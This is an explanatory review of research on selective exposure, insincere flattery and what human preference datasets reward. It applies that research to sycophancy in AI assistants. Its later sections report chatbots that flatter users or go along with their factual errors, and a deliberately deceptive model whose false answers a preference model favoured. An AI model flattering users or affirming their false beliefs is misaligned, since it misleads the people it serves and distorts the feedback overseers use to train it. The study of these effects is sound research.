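The Stanford students had to read both death penalty studies, but outside the laboratory people can skip a study they expect to dislike. Selective exposure means choosing information that supports one's existing attitudes, beliefs or decisions. The idea became prominent with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict, so someone who has just bought a car should prefer articles about its strengths to articles about its faults.

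Early experiments didn't clearly show that people prefer to read what they already agree with. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears concluded that experiments contradicted this idea about as often as they confirmed it. People do mostly encounter information they agree with, but they may be surrounded by it rather than choosing it. The best estimate of the preference now comes from *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues that pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants.

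### The standard experiment

Participants in these studies first state an opinion, report something they have done or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract in a 1981 experiment. They then choose what to read from a list of article titles or summaries, usually with equal numbers for and against their position. The researcher counts how many of each kind they pick.

On average, people preferred supporting articles, with a d of 0.36. Hart and colleagues convert between choices and d with a formula that amounts to:

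odds = exp(1.81 × d)

An effect size of d = 0.36 gives odds of 1.92 to 1. If people can pick only one of two articles, 66% pick the supporting one and 34% the opposing one. If they can pick as many as they like and pick half of them overall, the same d means they pick about 58% of the supporting articles and 42% of the opposing ones. The meta-analysis's summary that people are "almost twice as likely" to pick supporting articles therefore fits the first case better than the second.

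Results vary widely around the average. In a 1965 experiment on smoking, one group of smokers had a d of 3.32 in favour of supporting information. In another experiment from the same year, one group had a d of 1.50 in favour of opposing information.

The preference was weaker when people rated their interest in each article separately (0.26) than in the other studies (0.42), where they mostly chose or ranked articles. A thumbs-up also applies to one answer at a time, so it might favour agreement less than a choice between two answers does.

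### What makes the preference stronger

The table shows the average d in studies that compared different levels of the same factor. A higher number means a stronger preference for supporting articles.

| Factor | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Relevance to the person's values | 0.80 | – | 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | – | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
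| Quality of the supporting articles | 0.55 | – | -0.01 |
| Quality of the opposing articles | 0.38 | – | 0.13 |

People counted as highly committed if, for example, they had put a lot of effort into a decision or expected to justify it to an audience. Questions such as abortion and how to raise children counted as relevant to values, but a choice between gifts did not. The results for values and closed-mindedness each come from only 12 groups of participants, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

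In the meta-analysis, less confident people had a stronger preference for agreement. Hart and colleagues suggest that people avoid objections they doubt they can answer. The evidence for a difference between more and less confident people is mixed. Confident people had the stronger preference in both experiments in a 2002 master's thesis by Inge Brechan, who co-wrote the meta-analysis. The overall difference also falls just short of significance in a random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between studies.

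Quality here mostly means the expertise of the source. In one experiment about a financial decision, the source was either an economics professor or a 15-year-old student. When the supporting articles came from poor sources, people had no preference for them, presumably because a weak argument for your own side is little help. Expertise seems to work differently for feedback about oneself. In *Says Who?*, people preferred confirming feedback from a student but not from an experienced psychologist. So it is hard to predict from these studies whether users would want more agreement from an assistant if they trusted it more.

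All the factors that Hart and colleagues examined, including those in the next part, explain only about 20% of the variation between groups.

### When people want the other side

The preference reversed when opposing articles were more useful for something participants had to do. In a 1964 experiment by Lance Canon, for example, some participants expected to join a debate, so they needed to know what the other side would argue. Across 11 groups in this kind of situation, d was -0.39. With a choice of two articles, this would mean 67% picked the one they disagreed with.

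Supporting articles were more useful to people who expected to explain or defend their own opinion, and these people preferred them more strongly than usual (d = 0.54, or 73% choosing the supporting article when offered two). In the same set of studies, the preference was weaker when neither side was more useful (d = 0.19, or 59%).

Having something to gain or lose did not reliably strengthen people's preference for information that agreed with them. In a 1968 experiment, participants chose between potential dates, and only some expected to go on the date. In a 2003 experiment, some participants expected a prize for making the correct choice. Across studies that varied the personal stakes like this, the preference had an effect size (d) of 0.22 when the stakes were high and 0.28 when they were low, which is not a significant difference. One analysis of all the studies found a stronger preference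 when the stakes were high, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for how relevant the question was to people's values.

Being able to change a decision didn't make people more even-handed either. This is surprising, because people seem to prefer accurate feedback about themselves before a decision and positive feedback afterwards. Only 12 groups were in studies that compared reversible and irreversible decisions, so the question is still fairly open.

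The reversal is good evidence that people read what helps them with a task, but much weaker evidence that they become open-minded when they need the truth. Hart and colleagues interpret it as evidence that people sometimes care more about being accurate than about defending their views. But someone preparing for a debate can study her opponent's best arguments because she wants to win, without doubting her own position.

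For example, a man who thinks he should treat his back pain with rest has a strong reason to find out whether he is right. If he sees one article in favour of rest and one in favour of exercise, he can't tell from the titles which will help him more. He may well pick the one in favour of rest because he thinks it is more likely to be correct.

### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

When people must choose between a supporting article and an opposing one, their choice doesn't show whether they want agreement or dislike disagreement. *Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009) separated these motives by using real news stories, which can contain arguments for both sides.

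The participants were 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, one left-wing and one right-wing. Each saw the headline, source and a short excerpt of five stories about a political issue and ticked the ones they wanted to read. They rated how much support for their own opinion and how much opposition to it they expected in each story. They then had 15 minutes to read the stories they had ticked, while software recorded how long they kept each one open.

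The odds that a reader wanted a story rose by about 28% for each point of support they expected it to give their opinion, on a scale from 2 to 10. The odds fell by only about 6% for each point of opposition they expected, and that drop was not quite statistically significant. Once people had opened a story, they spent about 9% longer on it for each point of opposition they found and about 2% longer for each point of support.

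The extra reading time may have come from curiosity, but readers may also have been looking for flaws. Participants also chose the stories before rating them, which may have led them to expect more support from the ones they chose. However, three in five described themselves as strong partisans, about three times the national proportion. If even these people barely avoided opposing views, most readers probably don't avoid them much.

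People may seek out views they oppose if they can reply to them. *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias* (Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere, 2023) reports three experiments with 320 students in Germany, who read invented forum comments for and against alternative medicine. In the second experiment, half the participants rated how much they wanted to read more about each comment, and the other half how much they wanted to reply to it.

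Interest in reading more fell by 0.27 points, and interest in replying rose by 0.20, for each standard deviation of distance between the participant's attitude and the comment. People who could only read favoured comments they agreed with mainly when they thought those comments were good, while people who could reply mainly chose opposing comments they thought were bad.

The participants evidently wanted to argue. In the first experiment, where they wrote replies, the further a comment was from their own view, the more their reply disagreed with it. The pooled effect was small (d = 0.16), all the experiments used the same topic, and the third had to exclude many participants. Still, the result fits what happens in most online comment sections.

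Chatbot users can reply to an answer they disagree with, so that answer might get more responses as well as worse ratings. A company that treated longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction could then mistake users who are arguing with the chatbot for satisfied ones.

### What the user asks and what the assistant adds

People who use a search engine or a chatbot choose how to word their question before they see any answers, and the wording can be enough to produce a one-sided answer. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", then asked what they believed. On all six topics, people who had searched for a phrase agreed with it more than people who had searched for its opposite. The difference ranged from d = 0.29 for future crime rates to d = 1.39 for nuclear energy.

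The search results, rather than the phrases people typed, affected their beliefs. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same balanced results about caffeine, people's beliefs did not depend on which phrase they thought had produced those results. In another experiment, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

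The same thing happened with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. The effect size (d) was about 0.5 for nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates. An assistant can therefore strengthen a user's opinion just by answering a one-sided question, even if it has no tendency to flatter or agree with her.

The search terms people write themselves are much less one-sided than the phrases in these experiments. When participants wrote their own terms for the six topics, the correlation between their beliefs and the direction of the terms was between 0.13 and 0.24. It was higher (0.34) when they picked a food or drink they were unsure about. In an experiment on caffeine, people who started one point more positive on a seven-point scale ended up 0.64 points more positive after searching with their own terms, but the wording of the terms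 explained only 0.045 of this. Most of the rest probably came from people keeping their opinions.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, looked at questions and answers separately. They asked 115 Americans to research a political topic, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and write a short essay about it. Participants used either a conventional search engine or a GPT-4 chatbot. Both drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

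Each person's score was the percentage of their questions that leaned towards their opinion minus the percentage that leaned against it. Someone who asked three agreeing questions and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average was 1% with the search engine and 15% to 16% with the chatbot, depending on whether it cited its sources.

Chatbot users were not necessarily more biased overall. People with the search engine also favored their own side, clicking on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users may have done some of this selecting through their questions instead. The neutral chatbot also made no difference to how one-sided people's essays were.

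In a second experiment, the researchers added a chatbot that favoured the user's opinion and one that opposed it.

| Chatbot | Lean of the user's questions | Lean of the user's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 43% | 52% |
| Neutral | 16% | 35% |
| Disagreed with the user | 12% | 16% |

The comparison between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots is more reliable than comparisons with the neutral group, which came from the first experiment. It suggests that the assistant's answers affect what people ask next. One participant began a question with "Yeah, give me that information please", apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot. A record of a long conversation might therefore make a user look more biased than she was at the start. Researchers could measure only what the assistant adds by comparing its answers to the same neutral question with and without a statement of the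 user's opinion.

An assistant could also correct for the user's wording. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it didn't do this consistently, and they still found the usual effect when they tested the chatbot using caffeine as the topic.

### What this predicts about ratings

Users who already have an opinion will probably have a moderate preference for answers that support it. The 66% figure is a reasonable first guess for how often they will choose a supporting answer over an opposing one, but people in these studies were choosing articles they hadn't read. A rater has read both answers and may have found something useful in the one she disagrees with.

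These studies provide little evidence on ratings, and it is inconclusive. Sharma, Liao and Xiao let people rate the neutral chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Answers that agreed with the user received more votes of both kinds. About 78% of the votes on agreeing answers were positive, compared with 84% for opposing answers. There were few votes, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was significant.

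The preference for agreeing answers should shrink or reverse when a disagreeing answer is clearly more useful for the user's task. A programmer who is sure her bug is in one file will probably be pleased to hear it is in another, because she can check at once and fix it. A lawyer who asks for the weaknesses in his case should also prefer an answer that finds some. But high stakes alone may not be enough. A man who thinks his chest pain is indigestion badly needs the right answer, yet he may still prefer the one that agrees with him if he can't tell which is right.

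Garrett's results suggest that an assistant can include objections without losing much approval, as long as it also gives the case for the user's view. An answer with only objections should lose more approval.

Researchers could test how usefulness affects people's choices by showing them pairs of equally good answers, one for and one against their opinion. Some participants would have no particular task, some would have to make a decision that affected them, and some would have to prepare for a debate. If the older studies are a good guide, the first two groups should choose the answer that agrees with them more than half the time, at similar rates, and the third group should choose it only about a third of the time.

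## Flattery that its recipients recognise as insincere

Regular users of AI assistants often know that the assistant compliments almost everyone. Experiments on insincere praise suggest that knowing this only partly reduces the effect of compliments. People trust a flatterer less when they recognise the flattery, but they often still like him. Raters may therefore reward compliments even when they recognise them as insincere, and training on those ratings could make assistants more flattering.

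### A leaflet from an invented department store

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta asked students to read a leaflet for a new department store, which the researchers had made up, and judge the store. The leaflet described the store's goods, encouraged readers to shop there and praised their sense of style, although nobody at the store could have known how they dressed. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the students overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery with an ulterior motive.

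Chan and Sengupta suspected that the flattery might work anyway. They distinguished explicit attitudes, the considered evaluations that people report, from implicit attitudes, quick evaluations that may differ from them. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where both worked, some students had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. The researchers used the hurried answers to measure implicit attitudes. Hurried students thought far better of the leaflet and of the store's sincerity than unhurried students did.

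In another experiment, students chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The delay had an effect of about d = 0.7, using the same conversion from choices to d that Hart and colleagues used for selective exposure.

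Chan and Sengupta think that a reader praised by a store reacts warmly at first, then corrects that reaction when she considers why the store is praising her. The correction doesn't erase the first reaction, and after three days the correction comes to mind less easily. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes an experiment in which 55 students answered questions about the store, then answered more three days later. HKUST reports that by then the first reaction was guiding their behaviour. Since the store didn't exist, "behaviour" can only mean what they said they would buy or which coupon they took.

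Quick ratings were also better than considered ones at predicting how likely students said they were to shop at the store or join its club. When students read about drawbacks such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes, their considered ratings fell but their quick ratings did not.

Some students wrote about one of their own good traits, a form of self-affirmation, before they saw the leaflet. Their quick ratings of the store were lower than those of students who hadn't done this, and the gap between quick and considered ratings was smaller. According to Scientific American, other students wrote about part of their personality they would like to change, and flattery then had a stronger effect on their quick ratings. Chan and Sengupta conclude that flattery works because people want to feel good about themselves, which would explain why it had less effect on students who had just been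 thinking about their good traits.

This may not contradict self-verification theory. The theory implies that thinking about a fault should make praise seem less fitting, but a fault that someone has just written about isn't the same as a firm negative self-view. Even people with such a self-view chose praise when hurried in Swann's 1990 experiment, so people should be most likely to choose praise under a five-second limit.

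### How far to trust the leaflet experiments

The samples were small. In an experiment with 55 students split into two groups, a difference between 54% and 80% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the true effect of waiting could be anywhere from 2 to 50 points.

Choosing a coupon for a clothes shop is also a trivial decision. A student who remembers that the leaflet was insincere loses nothing by taking the coupon, since the clothes might still be good. Someone deciding whether to follow an assistant's advice about a tumour has much more reason to remember her doubts.

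It is also unclear whether five-second answers reveal a separate attitude. A hurried student may have only one attitude and report it before she has finished thinking about the store's motive. The coupon result doesn't settle this either, because three days later a student may remember reading something pleasant about the store but forget why she distrusted it.

Hurried people might also judge everything more kindly, whether or not it flatters them. But students who had written about a good trait rated the store lower under the same time limit, which counts against this explanation.

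Psychologists have had trouble reproducing another well-known case in which people seemed to hold two opposite attitudes at once. In a 2006 experiment by Rydell and colleagues, participants read about a person who behaved well while negative words flashed on the screen too briefly to read. They then rated the person favourably, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task, showed a negative attitude. *Of Two Minds* reports two attempts to repeat the experiment, with 593 people in four countries, and neither found this difference. The theory behind Chan and Sengupta's result has therefore lost some of its support, but the result could still be right, since their study used neither flashed words nor that test.

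Nobody seems to have repeated the leaflet experiments directly. FORRT's database page for the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which published the experiments, lists replication attempts for 14 papers, but not for this one. Eight of the 14 have a failed replication. That is a reason not to rely heavily on one paper with no known replication, though it isn't a fair estimate of how often the journal's findings fail, because researchers may prefer to repeat results they already doubt.

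Marketers have been less cautious. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* advises managers to flatter even customers they hardly know.

### Why recipients believe praise that onlookers doubt

Edward Jones wrote the founding book on ingratiation in 1964. He argued that people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a date, a loan or a good grade, according to the psychologist Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*. They mostly want things from people with more power, so flatterers typically have lower status than the people they flatter. An onlooker who sees an employee praise the manager who sets his pay will quickly guess that he is doing it to get something.

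The manager is less likely to guess. Jones thought that flatterers and their targets often avoid looking closely at the flattery, because both are getting what they want. The flatterer may not even notice that he is being insincere, and may think that the two of them simply get on well.

Researchers study flattery by having one participant receive it while another watches. Gordon's meta-analysis found that recipients and onlookers judge flatterers differently, and Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, offers an explanation. As Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) describe her work in *Too Naïve to Lead*, recipients think well of flatterers because they want to believe the praise. Onlookers gain nothing from believing it, so they are more likely to suspect a cynical motive.

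Recipients may have another reason to believe praise, which doesn't involve vanity. Suppose half of all dinner guests praise soup only when it is good, and the other half praise any soup. A cook who is 90% sure that his soup is good hears a guest praise it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the guest is one of the honest ones is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

Another guest hasn't tasted the soup and thinks it is as likely to be bad as good. Replacing 0.9 with 0.5 gives her only a 33% probability that the compliment is sincere. The cook trusts the compliment more because he has a higher opinion of the soup, which may be correct.

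The two explanations make different predictions about people who think badly of themselves. A cook who thinks there is only a 20% chance that his soup is good should think there is a 17% chance that the guest is being honest, which makes him more suspicious than the onlooker. If people instead believe praise because they want it to be true, he should still be less suspicious than the onlooker.

Rogers and colleagues mention other reasons why flattery works. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and they often feel they owe something in return for a compliment. Neither reason requires them to believe the compliment. A manager can know that an employee's praise is insincere and still feel rude turning down his request for a day off.

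### Onlookers' envy and contempt

Onlookers doubt the flatterer's motives, and they may also wish that somebody had praised them. *Flattery will get you everything* (Chan and Sengupta, 2017) describes an experiment in which 209 female students imagined overhearing a sales assistant compliment another customer. The compliment was meant to sound sincere. Some students answered under time pressure and others took their time.

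The hurried students disliked both the sales assistant and the customer, while the unhurried ones tended to approve of both. This is roughly the reverse of the leaflet result, where quick reactions were warmer than considered ones. Envy probably caused the dislike. People envy those who resemble them more than those who don't, and HKUST (2016) reports that onlookers' quick reactions were worse when the customer was similar to them.

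Onlookers were still more willing to buy stylish, expensive jeans instead of a cheaper, plainer pair, especially after a delay. Chan and Sengupta explain this as the onlookers' attempt to get rid of their envy. So onlookers, like recipients, can dislike a flatterer and still be influenced by him.

These experiments can't be compared directly with the leaflet experiments, because the recipients read insincere flattery from a shop, while the onlookers mostly heard a sincere-sounding compliment from a person. Some of the difference in results could come from the kind of praise rather than from whether people received it or saw someone else receive it. A cleaner experiment would have recipients and onlookers read the same words, as Cavazza and Guidetti did with their election speech.

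Rogers and colleagues studied how onlookers judge people who receive flattery. Across 13 studies, 4,612 participants judged leaders who had granted favours to people who flattered them. Participants often concluded that the leader was naive, and thought him less competent. They also felt less committed to him and saw his organisation as less fair.

Rogers and colleagues think onlookers expect the leader to share their suspicions. If the flattery looks transparent to them, they conclude that a leader who rewards it has missed something obvious. Rewarding flattery had a mixed effect on how warm the leader seemed. Granting a favour looks generous, which made leaders the onlookers didn't know seem warmer, but not established ones.

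A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is in a similar position to the flattered leader, and an outside rater reading the conversation might think the flattery has fooled her. But the comparison is limited, because coworkers miss out on a promotion when a manager gives it to a flatterer, while the rater loses nothing when an assistant tells a stranger her poem is wonderful.

### Random praise from a computer

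In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer, which people know doesn't admire them. The study had 41 people play a cooperative guessing game with a computer. Some received praise that the researchers had described as sincere. Others received praise that they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing. The rest received plain feedback with no praise.

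People who knew a computer's praise was random still reported a better mood than those who got plain feedback. They also rated the interaction and the computer more favourably and thought they had performed better. People who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way.

The most surprising effect is on people's opinion of their own performance. Random praise is as likely to follow a bad answer as a good one, so it shouldn't change how well people think they are doing. A better mood could explain the effect, since people who are enjoying a game may judge their own play more kindly.

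The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups was roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Sincere praise could have worked considerably better than random praise without the researchers detecting the difference. Plain feedback may also have been dull, in which case some of the benefit came from livelier messages rather than the compliments themselves.

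The students with the leaflet distrusted the praise because the store wanted their money. The people in the guessing game had no reason to suspect a motive, and knew only that the computer's compliments carried no information. A chatbot's compliments are probably more like the computer's. A user may suspect that the company wants her to come back, but she mostly notices that she would have got the same compliment for a worse question.

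### Whether people still treat computers socially

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves built a general theory, the media equation, on results like this. It holds that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to each other. According to the textbook A First Look, their method for designing a new experiment was to take an established finding, such as that people like praise from other people even when it is undeserved, then cross out "people" and write "media".

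Later experiments gave the theory less support. In Japan, 浦郷 and 入戸野 ran two experiments, with 72 and 60 people, in which a computer flattered, criticised or gave neutral messages during a quiz or an animal-guessing game. Contrary to their prediction, people didn't think highly of the flattering computer. It did leave them calmer and more relaxed, and they liked the critical computer least. The kind of message didn't affect whether people took the computer's suggestions or agreed to help update its database.

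In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured text conversation with a computer program. Those who thought they were talking to a person behaved more socially than those who knew it was a computer. Chiasson (2004) found that children responded positively to software whether or not it included social touches based on the media equation.

These results suggest that a computer's praise changes how people feel more reliably than what they do, and that people make more social effort for each other than for machines. None of them shows that people are indifferent to the praise. The programs were all far cruder than a modern assistant, which can praise a specific point in the second paragraph of a user's essay. That might make its praise more convincing, although people have now had years to get used to it.

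Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that human and AI flattery happen in different settings, however capable the program is. People usually flatter in meetings, classrooms or other places where others may be watching and can make fun of them afterwards. A chatbot flatters one user in private, so no colleague is there to show doubt when the user takes a compliment too seriously.

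### Compliments from a machine that seems to want nothing

More recent work suggests that people may trust praise from an AI system partly because it isn't a person. Usman, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Persuasive Power of AI Ingratiation*, found that people were more willing to accept product recommendations from an AI system that ingratiated itself with them. They attribute this to self-enhancement, since people want to believe that the AI's compliments are especially accurate and objective. When the AI seemed more humanlike, people were more likely to suspect an ulterior motive and resisted more.

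In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) report from five studies of service robots in shops that people responded better to flattery from robots than from human staff, but preferred sincere praise to come from humans. People thought human staff flattered them out of selfishness and praised them sincerely out of kindness, while robots didn't seem to have a motive for either.

The two papers differ on what makes people suspicious. Chai and colleagues found that making the robot look human made no difference, but that drawing attention to its thought processes led people to attribute motives to it and prefer praise to flattery. Many assistants now show users a version of their reasoning before answering. If the result carries over, users who read that an assistant plans to open with encouragement may take that encouragement less seriously.

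In the MIT experiment with fictitious predictions, the AI label made little difference to how much people preferred good news. This is some reason to doubt that people find an AI's compliments especially objective.

### Agreement with and without compliments

Sycophantic answers usually combine praise with agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated the two by having 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots, all based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Each chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the user's opinion. Two then took the user's side, whatever it was, while the other two kept presenting both benefits and risks. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and used phrases like "That's an excellent point!", and the other was professional and avoided praise.

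Participants then rated how artificial and insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot's manner | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot paid compliments, it seemed more authentic if it also gave the other side of the argument. When it didn't, it seemed more authentic if it agreed. There is good evidence that the effect of agreeing depended on whether the chatbot paid compliments, but the evidence for each difference on its own is weaker. Sun and Wang call the drop from 4.03 to 3.55 significant, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points, so it could be due to chance, as could the other difference.

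The comments that people wrote afterwards help to explain the pattern. Of those who met the agreeing, complimentary chatbot, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A 26-year-old man's chatbot gave no compliments, but Sun and Wang had instructed it to support whatever he thought. He noticed that it was agreeing with him but didn't think it was programmed to do so. He wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars", which is very close to Vonk's explanation of why flattery works.

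Sun and Wang conclude that combining agreement with compliments lowers trust. Their evidence is that the combination made the chatbot seem less authentic, and that people who found it less authentic trusted it less. But in the same experiment, agreement left people less irritated and compliments made the chatbot seem more sociable, and lower irritation and greater sociability were both associated with more trust. The overall effect on trust could therefore have been positive, negative or close to zero.

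The compliments may also have been less noticeable than intended. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so praise may not explain the difference. And most people's pride depends less on their views about driverless cars than on their own writing or marriage.

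If the result holds, training an assistant to stop complimenting people while still agreeing with them would make its agreement more believable. Among people who began with an opinion about driverless cars, 73% of those who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot ended with an opinion at least as strong, compared with 57% of those who talked to the neutral, balanced one. This is only weak evidence, because the result was exploratory and the average change in opinion was slightly larger with the balanced chatbot.

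Agreeing with something the user can see is false has a different effect from paying an insincere compliment. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with help from a language model, some using a version that went along with factual errors. These people relied on the model only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less at the end than at the beginning, while stated trust went up in the control group. Here the loss of trust affected what people did as well as what they said, presumably because a wrong answer is less useful to them, whereas an insincere compliment doesn't make a right answer any worse.

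### Warnings about automatic praise

Warning users that an assistant's praise is automatic should reduce their stated trust in the assistant more than their liking for it. Students who recognised the leaflet's flattery as insincere rated the store lower when they had time to think, but their first reaction to it was still warmer. In the guessing game, people liked the computer even though they knew its praise was random.

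Some users say they enjoy flattery from chatbots even though they recognise it as insincere. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* describes a woman, called Claire in the article, who finds ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust but enjoys its praise even while rolling her eyes. Several of the people interviewed had turned to a chatbot during grief, a break-up or trouble at work. This fits the finding that flattery had more effect on students who had just written about their faults.

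The liking that flattery produces may not last, though. All the interviewees who had relied heavily on a chatbot in a difficult period said that its validation eventually began to feel hollow, and one turned down the encouragement in his settings. The laboratory experiments exposed people to flattery only once, in a leaflet or a single game, so they don't show how people respond after hundreds of compliments.

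If the prediction is right, warning raters about flattery won't remove its effect from the preference data. A thumbs-up takes a second and doesn't show whether the user trusts the answer. A longer delay before rating isn't always better. A rater who thinks for a minute may discount the praise, but if she is asked days later which assistant she prefers, the flattering one could regain its advantage, as happened with the coupons.

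Researchers could test this by giving job applicants feedback from an AI assistant on their cover letters. Everyone would get the same criticisms, and half would also get compliments. Half of each group would first read a notice saying that the assistant compliments every letter. The applicants would rate how much they trusted and liked the assistant, then choose a few days later whether to use it again. The notice should reduce the effect of compliments on trust more than their effect on liking, measured in standard deviations. If it reduces both effects equally, people can discount flattery better than the leaflet experiments suggest.

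### What outside raters should penalise

Outside raters will probably mark down some flattery that recipients reward, because they gain nothing from a compliment to somebody else and are less likely to believe it. A rater who reads 50 conversations may also find that the assistant called every question unusually thoughtful, which a user who sees only her own conversation cannot see.

The research on onlookers gives this prediction only limited support, because its two main explanations fit chatbots badly. Onlookers suspect a human flatterer of wanting something, but people seem to attribute fewer motives to machines. Onlookers also envy a flattered person who resembles them, but an outside rater probably doesn't envy a stranger whose spreadsheet formula an assistant has praised. In Cavazza and Guidetti's research, onlookers even thought better of the flatterer. Outside raters may therefore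 be indifferent to mild compliments and penalise only repetitive or plainly undeserved ones.

To test this, researchers could take real conversations in which users shared their own work and prepare two versions of each reply, one with compliments and one without. Both the users and a group of strangers who had read the work would then choose between the versions. If users chose the complimentary version more often than strangers did, the reason could be that users know their own work better and have reason to think the compliments are true. To check for this, the researchers should include work that independent experts consider poor, and ask the users beforehand how good they think it is. If users who think badly of their own work still choose the complimentary version more often than strangers do, a high opinion of the work can't be the reason.

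## What human preference datasets reward

Several companies and research groups have published preference data, so researchers can check whether raters favour agreement when they judge real answers. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 with 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to what the user believed. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

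P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w23f23)))

Each f is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, -1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into features. If two answers differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, raters choose the one with more of it 56% of the time.

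A single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one when the researchers changed the analysis. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. With all 23 features, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

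The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and preferences include ordinary requests. If a user says she is vegetarian, a lentil recipe matches her preferences better than a bacon recipe, and she would be right to choose it. The feature also doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

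### Persuasive answers that are false

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people would choose an answer that matches a user's false belief or a true one that corrects it. They used 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they had a language model write thousands of paragraphs defending the misconception, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They compared the selected paragraphs with bare one-sentence corrections, such as "I don't think that's right", and with paragraphs explaining the mistake.

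The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That could be because the bare correction is unhelpful, since it tells the user only that she is wrong. The model usually scored the explained correction above the false paragraph. But for the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 was most inclined to treat as true, the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

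Five crowdworkers then compared each false paragraph with the explained correction. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They had no internet access and hadn't stated the misconception themselves, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the answer than from wanting agreement. People who already believed the misconception would presumably have chosen the correction less often.

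Raters can reward a truthful answer only if they recognise it as true. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues had a model instructed to deceive write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, then had the Claude 2 preference model pick the best. About 75% of its picks supported the misconception, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

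### Checking whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, tried to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy in October 2026. Their automated grader gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels:

- valid
- partially valid
- invalid, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space
- unsupported, such as that turmeric cures arthritis
- contested, such as that remote work is more productive
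- religious or value-based
- unverifiable, such as that the user's boss yelled at her today

The grader then rates the answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly validates it). Clarifying questions and neutral answers fall in between. Leaving out an important objection counts as more agreeable than staying neutral. The label and this rating together determine whether the answer was too agreeable.

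The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, when the answers differed |
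|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 58.9% |
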